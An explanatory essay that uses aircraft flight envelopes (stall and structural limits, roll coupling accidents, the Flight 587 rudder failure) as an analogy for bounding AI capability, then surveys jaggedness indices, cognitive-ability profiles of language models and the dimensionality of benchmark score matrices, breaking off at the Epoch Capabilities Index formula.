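# Can AI capability be bounded by a few variables, as an aircraft's flight envelope is?

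## What is a flight envelope, and why do a few variables suffice to draw it?

A flight envelope is the region of speed, altitude, load factor and related variables in which an aircraft can fly safely, or in which test pilots have shown it can. Engineers draw it as a closed shape on a chart, often with only two axes. A pilot who stays inside the shape can expect the aircraft to hold together and keep flying, even on a flight nobody has made before.

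A similar envelope would be useful for artificial intelligence. AI systems that write text and computer code are much better at some tasks than others, some of their skills could do harm, and nobody can test every possible use. Whether a short list of measurements could bound such a system depends first on why a short list works for aircraft. The reasons are mostly physical, but the list has sometimes been too short, and people have died as a result.

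Engineers use "flight envelope" in two senses. In design, it is the set of limits that the makers calculate and the regulators approve. In a test programme, it is the part of that region that pilots have flown successfully, which starts small. A crew flies a little faster or higher than last time, compares the measurements with the prediction, and moves on to the next point. A new aircraft's tested envelope can therefore be much smaller than its design envelope.

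### The speed and load-factor diagram

The most common version of the chart has speed along the bottom and load factor up the side. Load factor, written n, is lift divided by weight:

n = L / W

In straight and level flight, lift equals weight, so n is 1. In a level turn, the wing must both hold the aircraft up and pull it around the turn, so n rises to 1/cos θ, where θ is the bank angle. At 60 degrees, n is 2 and everyone aboard feels twice as heavy as usual. Pilots call this "2 g", although n is a ratio and has no units.

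The left edge of the envelope is the stall. A wing produces lift equal to ½ρV²S·C_L, where ρ is the density of the air, V the speed, S the wing area and C_L the lift coefficient. C_L grows with the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Past a critical angle the air stops following the wing's upper surface and lift drops, so C_L has a maximum, C_Lmax. Dividing the greatest possible lift by the weight gives the highest load factor that the wing can produce at each speed:

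n = ρV²S·C_Lmax / (2W)

This is a parabola that passes through n = 1 at the stall speed in level flight, V_s, so the formula simplifies to n = (V/V_s)². An aircraft at twice its stall speed can pull at most 4 g.

The strength of the structure sets the top edge. US rules require a light aircraft in the normal category to bear load factors from −1.52 to +3.8 without damage, and an acrobatic one from −3 to +6. For airliners the range is from −1 to at least +2.5. Designers call these limit loads, and usually multiply them by 1.5 to get the ultimate load, which the structure must bear without breaking. The right edge is the design diving speed, the highest speed for which regulators certify the aircraft. A similar stall curve and structural line form the bottom edge, where the load factor is negative.

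If an aircraft stalls at 60 knots in level flight and has a 3.8 g limit, its stall curve meets the structural line at the speed V where (V/60)² = 3.8. That gives V = 60 × √3.8, or about 117 knots.

| Speed (knots) | Highest n the wing can produce | Result of pulling back hard |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.0 | The wing stalls at once |
| 90 | 2.25 | The wing stalls, well below the structural limit |
| 117 | 3.8 | The wing stalls just as the structure reaches its limit |
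| 140 | 5.4 | The structure passes its limit before the wing stalls |

Below 117 knots the wing stalls before it can produce enough lift to damage the airframe. Above that speed the pilot has to limit the load. Pilots of light aircraft call the speed at this corner of the diagram the manoeuvring speed. Many people are surprised that it is lower for a lighter aircraft, where the same lift produces a higher load factor. At 80 per cent of full weight it is 117 × √0.8, or about 105 knots, so each diagram applies to only one weight.

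Altitude matters because air gets thinner with height. At about 22,000 feet the air is half as dense as at sea level, so the aircraft in the example stalls there at a higher true speed, 85 knots (60 × √2). For fast aircraft, the upper speed limit falls with altitude. Shock waves form on the wing and shake it as the aircraft nears the speed of sound, and sound travels more slowly in the colder air higher up. On a chart of speed against altitude, the two limits meet at a point pilots call the coffin corner. The Lockheed U-2 spy plane flew so near this point that the two limits could be as little as 5 knots apart.

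Engine power limits how high most aircraft can fly. A Cessna 150, a small trainer, needs about 60 of its engine's 100 horsepower to fly level at 2,500 feet and 90 miles an hour, and can use the other 40 to climb. That surplus shrinks with altitude, and the aircraft's ceiling is the altitude where it reaches zero.

### Why so few variables are enough

The coefficient C_L stands in for the flow of air over the whole wing, which is a very complicated thing. Dimensional analysis explains how one number can do this. Its premise is that a physical law cannot depend on anyone's choice of units. Suppose that the force F on a body of fixed shape depends on the air's density ρ, its viscosity μ, the speed of sound a, the body's speed V and length ℓ, and the angle of attack α. With F, that makes seven quantities, and three basic units (mass, length and time) suffice to measure them all. The law must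 then reduce to a relation among 7 − 3 = 4 pure numbers:

F / (½ρV²ℓ²) = f(α, V/a, ρVℓ/μ)

The term on the left is a force coefficient, like C_L. V/a is the Mach number, the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. The last term, ρVℓ/μ, is the Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in the air. A small model in a wind tunnel has the same coefficients as the full-size aircraft if α and these two numbers match. When engineers cannot match all three, they apply corrections.

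Even air density ρ and speed V mostly act together, through the pressure ½ρV². An airspeed indicator measures this pressure. The airspeed reading at which an aircraft stalls therefore hardly changes with altitude, although the true speed does, so the pilot can remember one number instead of a table.

The function f mostly changes smoothly, so engineers can measure it at a modest number of points and draw curves through the results. If f jumped between measurements, a short list of variables would be of little use. Engineers measure more closely near the stall and near the speed of sound, where f changes fast. The changes there can be large. In Canadian flight tests of a business jet, buffeting began at an angle of attack of about 17 degrees at 13,000 feet, but at only 7 degrees at 45,000 feet.

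The Space Shuttle was a severe test of this. *Coupling Dynamics in Aircraft* (Day, 1997), a technical history written for NASA, charts the Shuttle's stability coefficients against Mach number and angle of attack. The Shuttle could not work up to re-entry in small steps, as other new aircraft do, because its first return from orbit had to pass through every speed from hypersonic to landing. Its engineers relied almost entirely on ground tests and calculation, and also simulated flights with deliberately worsened coefficients to see how much margin they had. Measurements from the first three orbital flights agreed well with the predictions, except for one coefficient at some hypersonic speeds. This is good evidence for interpolation, and for some extrapolation, in a field where the governing physics is well understood.

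Each edge of the envelope also has an identifiable cause: something fails or falls short there. Engineers understand these causes and can often study them without flying. They can bend a wing on the ground until it breaks, watch the air separate from a model in a wind tunnel, or compare an engine's power with the power needed for level flight.

However, the derivation assumes a body of fixed shape in steady motion, with no sideways component to the airflow. It has no term for how fast the aircraft is rotating, where its mass lies, or what the pilot did a few seconds earlier, though for several decades these omissions caused few problems.

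### Roll coupling

An aircraft can rotate about three axes, in pitch (nose up or down), roll (one wing down) and yaw (nose left or right). The USAF Test Pilot School training text *Roll Coupling* (1989) describes coupling as a disturbance about one axis causing a disturbance about another. Before the end of the Second World War, coupling caused little trouble except in spins, and engineers could calculate pitching motion separately from rolling and yawing, which they handled together.

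The fast jets of the early 1950s had short, thin wings and carried most of their mass in a long fuselage. Spinning exactly about its own length has little effect on such a fuselage, but if the axis is a few degrees off, the mass towards the two ends swings outwards and tends to turn the fuselage broadside to the motion. The tail resists this like a spring, returning a displaced nose at one natural frequency in pitch and another in yaw. When the roll rate reaches the lower of these frequencies, the disturbance resonates and the nose swings away violently.

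William Phillips of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, worked all this out in a 1948 technical note and proposed remedies. According to Day, the note was regarded as an intellectual exercise until 1954, when real aircraft began to behave as it described.

One of them was the Douglas X-3, a research jet whose mass, as NASA explains, lay along a long narrow fuselage between stubby wings. On 27 October 1954 the NACA pilot Joseph Walker rolled it abruptly at Mach 0.92 and 30,000 feet. The aircraft also pitched up 20 degrees and yawed 16, and it gyrated for five seconds before he regained control. The accelerations had not been excessive, so he went on to his next test point, a faster roll in a dive. This time, by NASA's account, the load factor went to −6.7 and then to +7. (The same account puts the speed at Mach 1.154, while Day gives 1.05.)

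In the same year, the same phenomenon killed George Welch, North American Aviation's chief test pilot, in an F-100A fighter. NACA then tested its own F-100A in a long series of rolls. In the worst, at Mach 0.7 and 32,000 feet, the aircraft reached a sideslip angle of 26 degrees and −4.4 g, 1.5 times its design limit. A chart of speed and altitude doesn't show that combination as dangerous. The F-100A could fly faster than sound in level flight, so Mach 0.7 was a moderate speed for it.

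The rate of roll mattered, and engineers calculated its critical value as 1.6 radians per second, or about 90 degrees per second. The angle of attack at the start of the roll also mattered. The direction of the roll mattered too, because the spinning engine acts as a gyroscope. In simulations of the F-100A, the peak motions were 30 per cent larger in left rolls than in right ones. Engineers could not reproduce any of these effects with the older practice of calculating pitch separately from roll and yaw. They had to solve five equations of motion together, which analog computers had only just made practical.

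North American found a comparatively simple remedy in larger tail fins. The largest, 27.5 per cent bigger than the original, roughly doubled the aircraft's tendency to point into the airflow. With a larger tail, the F-100A had little or no further trouble in service. The Douglas Skyray instead kept its shape and flew under tighter manoeuvring limits.

The loss of the Bell X-2, a rocket aircraft, in the same period supports a different conclusion. Day, its NACA project engineer, and his colleagues had programmed a simulator with the aircraft's measured behaviour. Their flight data on stability and control ended at Mach 2.4, and they extended the curves to Mach 3 with wind-tunnel results and theory. In the extended simulation, the controls rolled the aircraft the wrong way at high angles of attack, and violent coupling followed. They told the pilots to keep the angle of attack low until the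 aircraft had slowed to Mach 2.4. Pete Everest reached Mach 2.87 in July 1956 and waited until he had slowed to Mach 2.2 before turning for home.

On 27 September Milburn Apt's rocket burned 15 seconds longer than predicted. It took him to Mach 3.2 and farther from his landing site than planned, and he turned early. He lost control over about 17 seconds, roll coupling followed for one second, and the aircraft entered a fatal spin. Day writes that the film from the flight recorders looked exactly like the traces from the training runs.

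Engineers had found the edge of the X-2's envelope in advance by extrapolating in Mach number and angle of attack, and the aircraft crossed it anyway. The F-100A is more troubling for anyone drawing an envelope, because its pilots were nowhere near a charted edge. The list of variables that had been adequate for one generation of aircraft became inadequate when designers moved the mass into the fuselage, and this could be seen only from Phillips's theory, not from the charts.

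### Flight 587

On 12 November 2001 American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300, crashed shortly after take-off from New York when its fin broke off, killing all 260 people aboard and five on the ground. *Safety Recommendation* (2004), a letter from the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces the failure to the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive" use of the rudder pedals. It lists the A300's rudder design and the airline's training programme as contributing causes. The aircraft was flying below its manoeuvring speed when the fin broke off.

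Designers define manoeuvring speed as the highest speed at which an aircraft in steady 1 g flight can withstand one abrupt, full movement of one control. The calculation treats each axis separately and assumes that the aircraft then returns to steady flight. Many pilots thought that flying below this speed protected the aircraft against much more. A manager at American Airlines told the investigators that most of the airline's pilots believed full rudder in alternating directions was harmless below it. An official handbook had encouraged this belief by stating that "any combination of flight control usage" should not overload the aircraft below that speed.

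The diagram of speed and load factor does not support that reading. Below the corner speed, the wing stalls before its lift can break anything, but the load on the fin comes from the side and is not included in the load factor, n. Full rudder swings the nose, so the aircraft moves partly sideways through the air. If the pilot reverses the rudder at the extreme of the swing, the next swing goes further. The first officer of Flight 587 made five alternating full rudder inputs. At that speed, no single input was necessarily dangerous, but the danger built up over the sequence, which a point on the diagram cannot represent.

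The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, responded in stages. Its *Maneuvering Speed Limitation Statement* (2010) requires flight manuals to warn that an aircraft may break at any speed if the pilot makes rapid, large, alternating control inputs, or full inputs about more than one axis at once. The warning corrected how pilots understood the envelope but did not change the aircraft.

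The FAA's *Yaw Maneuver Conditions* (2022) went further, because warnings had not been enough. In 2008, after years of revised manuals and training, the pilot of an Air Canada flight made four rudder reversals and exceeded the limit load by 29 per cent. An international survey had also found that pilots used the rudder more than the FAA's experts had thought, and often in ways that manufacturers advised against. An Interflug aircraft over Moscow in 1991 and another American Airlines flight in 1997 had both exceeded their ultimate loads, and their fins held only because they were stronger than the rules required.

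Under the new rule, makers of new airliners with powered rudders must show that the structure survives a full pedal input followed by three full reversals. Airbus and Textron Aviation argued for a single reversal, saying that such events are rare and that a stronger fin may weigh more. The FAA kept to three because manufacturers' data showed that the sideslip, and with it the load on the fin, grows with each reversal up to the third and hardly at all after that. So this hazard also had a limit, which engineers could find once they knew to look for it. The table of contents of the US design rules, as published by Brazil's aviation authority, ANAC, now lists the manoeuvring envelope alongside separate conditions for gusts, rolling, yaw and rudder reversals.

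### Four conditions for a usable envelope

From the physics and the accidents together one can work out what an envelope needs if people are to rely on it.

1. A few variables account for behaviour. For lift, dimensional analysis brings the list down to angle of attack, Mach number and Reynolds number.
2. Engineers can interpolate behaviour between tested points. The coefficients mostly vary smoothly, and engineers know roughly where they do not.
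3. The region closes at a limit that someone can find. The wing stalls, the structure yields or the engine has no more power to give, and tests can locate each of these.
4. The hazards depend on those same variables. This is the condition that failed in the F-100A and again in Flight 587.

An envelope can meet some of these conditions and fail others. A perfect chart of the F-100A's lift, with no gaps and every edge marked, would have met the first three but not the fourth, because it would not have shown the roll that killed Welch. The fourth is the hardest to check, since more measurements of the same variables cannot reveal a missing one. In one of the aviation cases the warning came from a theory of the mechanism, and in the other it came from accidents and near-accidents. Engineers could then repair the envelope, with a bigger tail or an extra design rule, because they understood why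 the aircraft had failed.

Applying the same conditions to AI requires a few terms. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a text piece by piece, which lets it answer questions, write software or operate other programs. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A model's capability is what it can do when someone has set it up to do the task well. Its propensity is what it tends to do when more than one action is available. The two are easy to separate for an airliner, because the airframe determines what the aircraft can do and the pilot determines what it does, whereas in a language model the same training produces both.

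## How uneven are AI systems from one task to the next?

Small changes in speed or angle of attack mostly cause small changes in an aircraft's lift, but it is hard to say what a small change in task would be for a language model. A model may do one task well and fail at another that looks equally difficult to a person. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, and they usually judge it against the human pattern of skills. A short list of measurements might predict performance on untested tasks if models share a pattern of strengths and weaknesses, but it could hardly do so if every model were uneven in its own way.

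### The consultants' experiment

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment at the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in full in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, but their September 2023 working paper had already made the phrase popular. The experiment used GPT-4 as OpenAI offered it in the spring of 2023, so the technology is now dated.

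The researchers recruited 758 of the firm's consultants. Each first did a practice task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with videos and documents on how to write good prompts.

About half of the consultants (385) worked on 18 tasks involved in developing a new shoe, such as proposing ten ideas for a neglected sport, dividing up the market and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked that GPT-4 could produce useful answers to these from simple prompts. On average, consultants with AI completed 12.2 per cent more of the tasks and worked 25.1 per cent faster than those without it. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from gave answers written without AI an average of 4.4 out of 10, compared with 5.7 for those written with AI and 5.9 for those written with AI and the prompting advice.

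The other 373 consultants had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most room to grow. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes containing details that changed the answer. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5 per cent were right, compared with 70.6 per cent of those with GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those with both GPT-4 and the prompting advice. The gap between the two AI groups was significant only at the 10 per cent level, so the advice may not have lowered accuracy. Graders found the AI users' recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong.

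The consultants were experienced and doing familiar work, yet many did not notice that they had moved from a task where GPT-4 helped to one where it made them less accurate. This is good evidence that human judgements of difficulty are a poor guide to where a model will fail. It is weaker evidence about the shape of the frontier, because only one task lay outside it, and the researchers had adjusted that task over several rounds of testing until it was hard for GPT-4. They also measured consultants working with GPT-4, so some of the lost accuracy comes from consultants trusting the model too much.

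The frontier in the paper is also a metaphor. Dell'Acqua and colleagues draw it without measured axes, so nobody could use the drawing to tell which side a new task falls on. They add that any task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out.

### Measuring jaggedness

People noticed this kind of unevenness long before language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that low-level perception took a computer far more work than high-level reasoning. Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) start from this observation, known as Moravec's paradox, in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* and propose a way to measure the unevenness.

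Their first step is to convert the model's score x on each task into a distance from the human average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average human score and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. Any z above 3 counts as 3, and any z below −3 counts as −3, so that one extreme result does not swamp the others. The jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of the z values over all N tasks:

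J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

where z̄ is their average. A model that beats people by the same margin at everything has a J of 0, and so does one that is equally bad at everything. J can't go above 3.

Morris and colleagues give an example using two of Google's models and two tests. The mathematics test is the 2025 AIME, a 15-question American competition paper. The visual test is ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one.

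| Model and test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

If human scores follow a bell curve, Gemini 2.5 Pro was in roughly the top 3 per cent of people in mathematics and the bottom 16 per cent in visual reasoning. With two tasks, J is half the difference between the two z values, which is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model looks both better and more even across tasks. But two tasks can only illustrate the method, which is all Morris and colleagues use them for.

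The answer in this example also depends on the researcher's choices, including which people form the baseline. The mathematics figures come from students who had to qualify for the AIME through earlier competitions, while the visual figures come from a general sample. Most adults would probably score close to zero on the AIME, so if they were the mathematics baseline, both models would reach the cap of 3 in mathematics and the two indices would be about 2.0 and 1.3.

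The tests also have a maximum score. A model that got everything right would have a z of 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 in visual reasoning, so its J would be 0.47 even though it showed no weakness on either test. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already near the maximum in mathematics, so its successor had much more room to improve on the visual reasoning puzzles, which accounts for part of the fall in the index.

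The list of tasks may matter most. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro took nine mathematics tests, with the same z on each, and one set of visual puzzles. Its index would drop to 0.90, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's, without any change to the model.

No list of abilities or tasks is neutral. Psychologists' classifications of mental abilities have ten to twenty headings, few enough for a chart. But they may leave out AI skills that have no human counterpart, and Morris and colleagues point out that good scores on the listed abilities may not carry over to practical work. Lists of work skills are closer to practice but much longer. The American O*NET database has 232 work activities, and the European ESCO has about 14,000 skills. A list of what people currently use AI for would go out of date as their habits changed.

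So a value of J means little without its baseline and its list. The separate z values are more informative, and Morris and colleagues want developers to publish those too. They also point out that one could extrapolate a smooth model's abilities fairly easily, but someone who tracks only the general level of a jagged model may miss a sudden spike in one skill. Jaggedness can therefore make an envelope harder to draw.

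### Ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the best-known profiles of this kind. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the range and the quality of its thinking. The paper measures this with ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built up from about a century of test results.

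| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks in two abilities and no marks in storing long-term memories. A test of this might require the system to recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day, or to summarise the ending of a draft novel from yesterday. In retrieving memories, both models got their 4 points for fluency and none for avoiding invented facts.

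Applying the formula for J to these columns gives a spread of 2.7 points for GPT-4 and 3.1 points for GPT-5, which aren't comparable with the Gemini figures because the units differ. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the total more than doubled and the profile became slightly more uneven. The two Gemini models showed the opposite pattern on two tests, and each result is correct for its own list.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total can mislead, because a system with 90 points but no long-term memory would still have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly objects that an ordinary average lets excellence in one ability hide the complete absence of another. Both models would score zero under a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead proposes comparing a system with a sample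 of people on each of ten faculties, to see whether it beats the median person on all of them.

It is harder to say whether a gap still counts once engineers have found a way round it. Developers make up for missing memory by giving the model all the relevant text, such as an entire codebase, each time, and for unreliable recall by letting it search. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they give a false impression of general ability. Supplying all the text each time takes a lot of computation, and it fails when a job requires weeks of accumulated experience.

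That is fair if the aim is to define intelligence. It is less helpful for bounding what a system might do in use, since a model with a search engine can answer the question. Morris and colleagues likewise note that tools could substantially change the performance of both people and models, and suggest measuring the whole system as well as the bare model. An envelope for the bare model would not necessarily fit the whole system, or vice versa.

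GPT-5 has had several successors, so its column no longer describes the best systems. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed the totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Eight capabilities

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) covers newer models and far more questions. The researchers want to predict how a system will do on work that nobody has tested it on. They compare the problem to the high jump, where knowing that an athlete can jump two metres is more useful than knowing that she cleared 85 per cent of her attempts with the bar at a different height each time.

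The researchers therefore had two language models rate 19,535 questions from 22 existing benchmarks on how much each demanded of 18 mental capabilities, on a scale from 0 to 5. The two models' ratings differed too much on two of the capabilities, so the researchers dropped those. They merged the other 16 into eight, because difficult questions tend to require several capabilities at once and the data could not separate them.

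The next step was to estimate each system's own level c on each capability. In the researchers' statistical model, the chance of a right answer depends on the margin between that level and the question's demand D:

m = c − D

A question that makes several demands has several margins. The researchers combine these using a soft minimum, which gives the smallest margin the most influence, so a system with excellent language and poor planning will probably fail a question that requires both. They tested the procedure on 20 simulated systems whose true levels they knew, and recovered the shape of the profiles well. This shows that the estimation works if the assumptions hold, but they had not yet tested whether demands in real tasks combine as a soft minimum.

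They profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average level, at 3.70, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 3.38, and the other four were between about 2.6 and 2.9. Levels varied much more between capabilities than between systems. The six systems averaged 5.6 on semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings), about 4 on social cognition and language, 2.0 on planning, 1.2 on instrumental reasoning, and 0.3 on object permanence (understanding that things still exist when out of sight). All six had much the same relative strengths and weaknesses, but at different overall levels.

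If that result holds up, it suggests that a short list of variables could work. Models with the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses differ mainly in overall capability, so one dimension can account for most of the differences between them, even if each model is very uneven across tasks.

The estimates are hard to compare across capabilities, because a demand of 4 on one is not meant to equal a demand of 4 on another, and the study has no human scores to calibrate them. If the raters rated hard questions about objects too low, every system would appear weak at them, and some of the shape that the systems' profiles share would come from the rating scale. The systems' raw accuracy varied much less, from 46 per cent on questions that involve object permanence to 65 per cent on those that involve social cognition. The estimates for the three weakest capabilities also correlate with those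 for other capabilities, at 0.61 to 0.73, so it is hard to tell exactly which capabilities are weak. No question in the set had a demand of 5, so the 5.6 for semantic memory is an extrapolation.

The sample of systems is also small, with six models from two companies, and none was among the strongest available when the study appeared. The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, already departs from the common pattern by partly overcoming the shared weakness in planning. It scored 4.25 there, nearly two levels above the next system at 2.37, while its knowledge and language were only a little better than the others'.

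### Is the unevenness shrinking?

The most striking case of a weakness disappearing is on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the visual puzzles in the Gemini example. Its designers wanted problems that people can solve without special knowledge and models cannot solve from memory. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that people succeeded in 62 per cent of 13,405 recorded attempts, with a median time of 2.2 minutes, and that leading AI systems scored under 5 per cent when the test came out in 2025.

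A leading model scored 3.0 per cent on these puzzles in May 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 85.0 per cent, according to Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, and by September the best score was about 95 per cent. In sixteen months, the best models went from far behind people to beating the typical human attempt. Descriptions of a model's weak points are therefore likely to be out of date within months. A July 2026 review by Margondai and colleagues, for example, still lists these puzzles among the more durable human advantages, based on results from the end of 2025.

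Other weaknesses have lasted longer, or at least nobody has yet shown that they are gone. The review by Margondai and colleagues includes long projects, knowing when one is wrong, learning from little data, and physical work. Robots succeeded at only 12 per cent of real household tasks in the figures it cites for 2026. On a set of research-engineering problems, AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high when both had 32. (Those last figures date from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal at long tasks since.)

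AI systems can also be uneven within a single subject. When GPT-5.5 came out, it had the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, had recorded on a test of factual knowledge. But on the same test, it was worse than other leading models at avoiding made-up answers. A reader who saw only the accuracy score would have overestimated its reliability.

Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last. One possible cause is that developers now train models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. Andrej Karpathy, an AI developer whom Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote, wrote in 2025 that models "spike" in ability around such problems. This training will presumably keep pushing some skills ahead of the rest as long as only some kinds of work are easy to check. Morris and colleagues suggest that such training may increase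 jaggedness and that more or different training text may reduce it, but they leave both ideas for others to test.

They also set out the opposing view, that jaggedness is a temporary stage in AI development, because a sufficiently advanced system might be able to teach itself whatever it was bad at. Hendrycks and colleagues give a more practical reason to think unevenness can be reduced, tracing much of it to specific bottlenecks, above all the lack of long-term memory. They worry that workarounds for these bottlenecks lead people to conclude that intelligence is too jagged to understand systematically. If they are right, one engineering advance could correct the largest weakness in the profile and improve performance on many tasks at once.

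The ARC-AGI-2 results partly fit the second view, since they show how quickly a particular weakness can disappear. They are weaker evidence that weaknesses in general are disappearing, because people who design such tests look for tasks that humans find easy and models find hard, and developers then have a strong incentive to work on those tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues add that companies sometimes train on material very similar to the tests. Weaknesses that no benchmark measures may be disappearing more slowly, but finding out would require tests that developers had no chance to prepare for.

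The jaggedness index, J, cannot by itself show how uneven AI systems are, because it caps z values at 3. A model that scores at least three standard deviations above the human average on every task has a J of 0, even if it is slightly superhuman at some tasks and vastly superhuman at others. That difference would matter a great deal to a safety assessor.

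## How many dimensions do benchmark scores have?

A model can be very uneven across tasks and still be easy to describe, as long as other models are uneven in the same way. Suppose three models have these scores out of 100 on three benchmarks:

| | Coding | Visual puzzles | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Model B | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Model C | 70 | 10 | 40 |

Researchers call a table like this, with one row per model and one column per benchmark, a score matrix. Each model is jagged, with 60 points between its best subject and its worst. But in every subject A scores 10 points higher than B, and B scores 10 points higher than C, so anyone who knows one of a model's scores can work out the other two.

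Subtracting each column's average (80, 20 and 50) turns the rows into (10, 10, 10), (0, 0, 0) and (−10, −10, −10), which are all multiples of (1, 1, 1). On a plot with one axis per benchmark, the three models would lie on a straight line, so they differ along one dimension. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of basic rows from which one can build all its rows by scaling and adding, so the table has rank 1 after the subtraction. If it had rank 2, describing each model's row would take two numbers, one for each basic row.

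Jagged models can have low-dimensional scores because jaggedness is unevenness among one model's skills, while dimensionality depends on how models differ from one another. Subtracting each benchmark's average across models removes any pattern of strengths and weaknesses that all the models share. Prunty and colleagues profiled six systems that roughly fit this case, with similar profiles at different overall levels.

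A fourth model that scored 80, 60 and 50 would match B except on visual puzzles, and the table would then need a second dimension. Without such a model, the scores don't show that the weakness on visual puzzles can disappear while the other scores stay the same. The line also can't predict scores on a benchmark that no model has taken, because nobody knows that benchmark's average.

### Components and factors

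Real scores never fall exactly on a line, and even a little noise gives a matrix the highest rank it can have. Researchers therefore look for how many dimensions account for most of the differences between models. They usually use principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the models are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Each direction is a component, a weighted sum of the benchmarks. Statisticians measure the spread as variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

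If an analyst first rescales every benchmark to have a variance of 1, the result depends only on the correlations between benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means that scores on two benchmarks rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no such relationship. Suppose that three benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.8:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
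| Benchmark 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Benchmark 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Benchmark 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

The variance along each component is an eigenvalue of this matrix, the factor by which the matrix multiplies a vector in that direction. The matrix multiplies (1, 1, 1), which weights the benchmarks equally, by 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. It multiplies any vector whose weights add up to zero, such as (1, −1, 0), by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Two such vectors can be at right angles to each other, so the eigenvalues are 2.6, 0.2 and 0.2. They add up to 3, the total variance of the three benchmarks, and the first component holds 2.6/3, or 87 per cent, of it.

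Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, condense a list of eigenvalues λ into one number, the effective dimensionality:

ED = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here the formula gives 3² / (2.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 9/6.84, or about 1.3. It would give 1 if one component held all the variance, and 3 if the three components shared it equally.

Factor analysis is a related method that psychologists developed to study human intelligence. It treats each score as the sum of a shared part and a part specific to that benchmark. With a single factor, the rescaled score z of model m on benchmark b is:

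z = a_b·f_m + e_mb

where f_m is the model's level on the factor, a_b is the benchmark's loading (how strongly its scores depend on the factor) and e_mb is the specific part. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, prefer factor analysis because a single erratic benchmark can dominate a principal component.

In the example, a loading of √0.8, or about 0.89, on each benchmark reproduces every correlation exactly, because the product of any two loadings is 0.8. The factor accounts for 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 87 per cent for the first principal component. Both figures are correct, but percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

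Researchers must also decide how many dimensions to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which here leaves one component. Keeping 90 per cent of the variance would require two. Parallel analysis keeps the components whose eigenvalues are larger than those from random data of the same size.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a score that assumes one dimension is enough. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method with researchers at Google DeepMind in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. They wanted to follow progress over many years, which no single benchmark allows, because weak models all score near the bottom, strong ones all score near the top, and models now pass through the useful range in between very quickly.

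The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score, as a fraction, is an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

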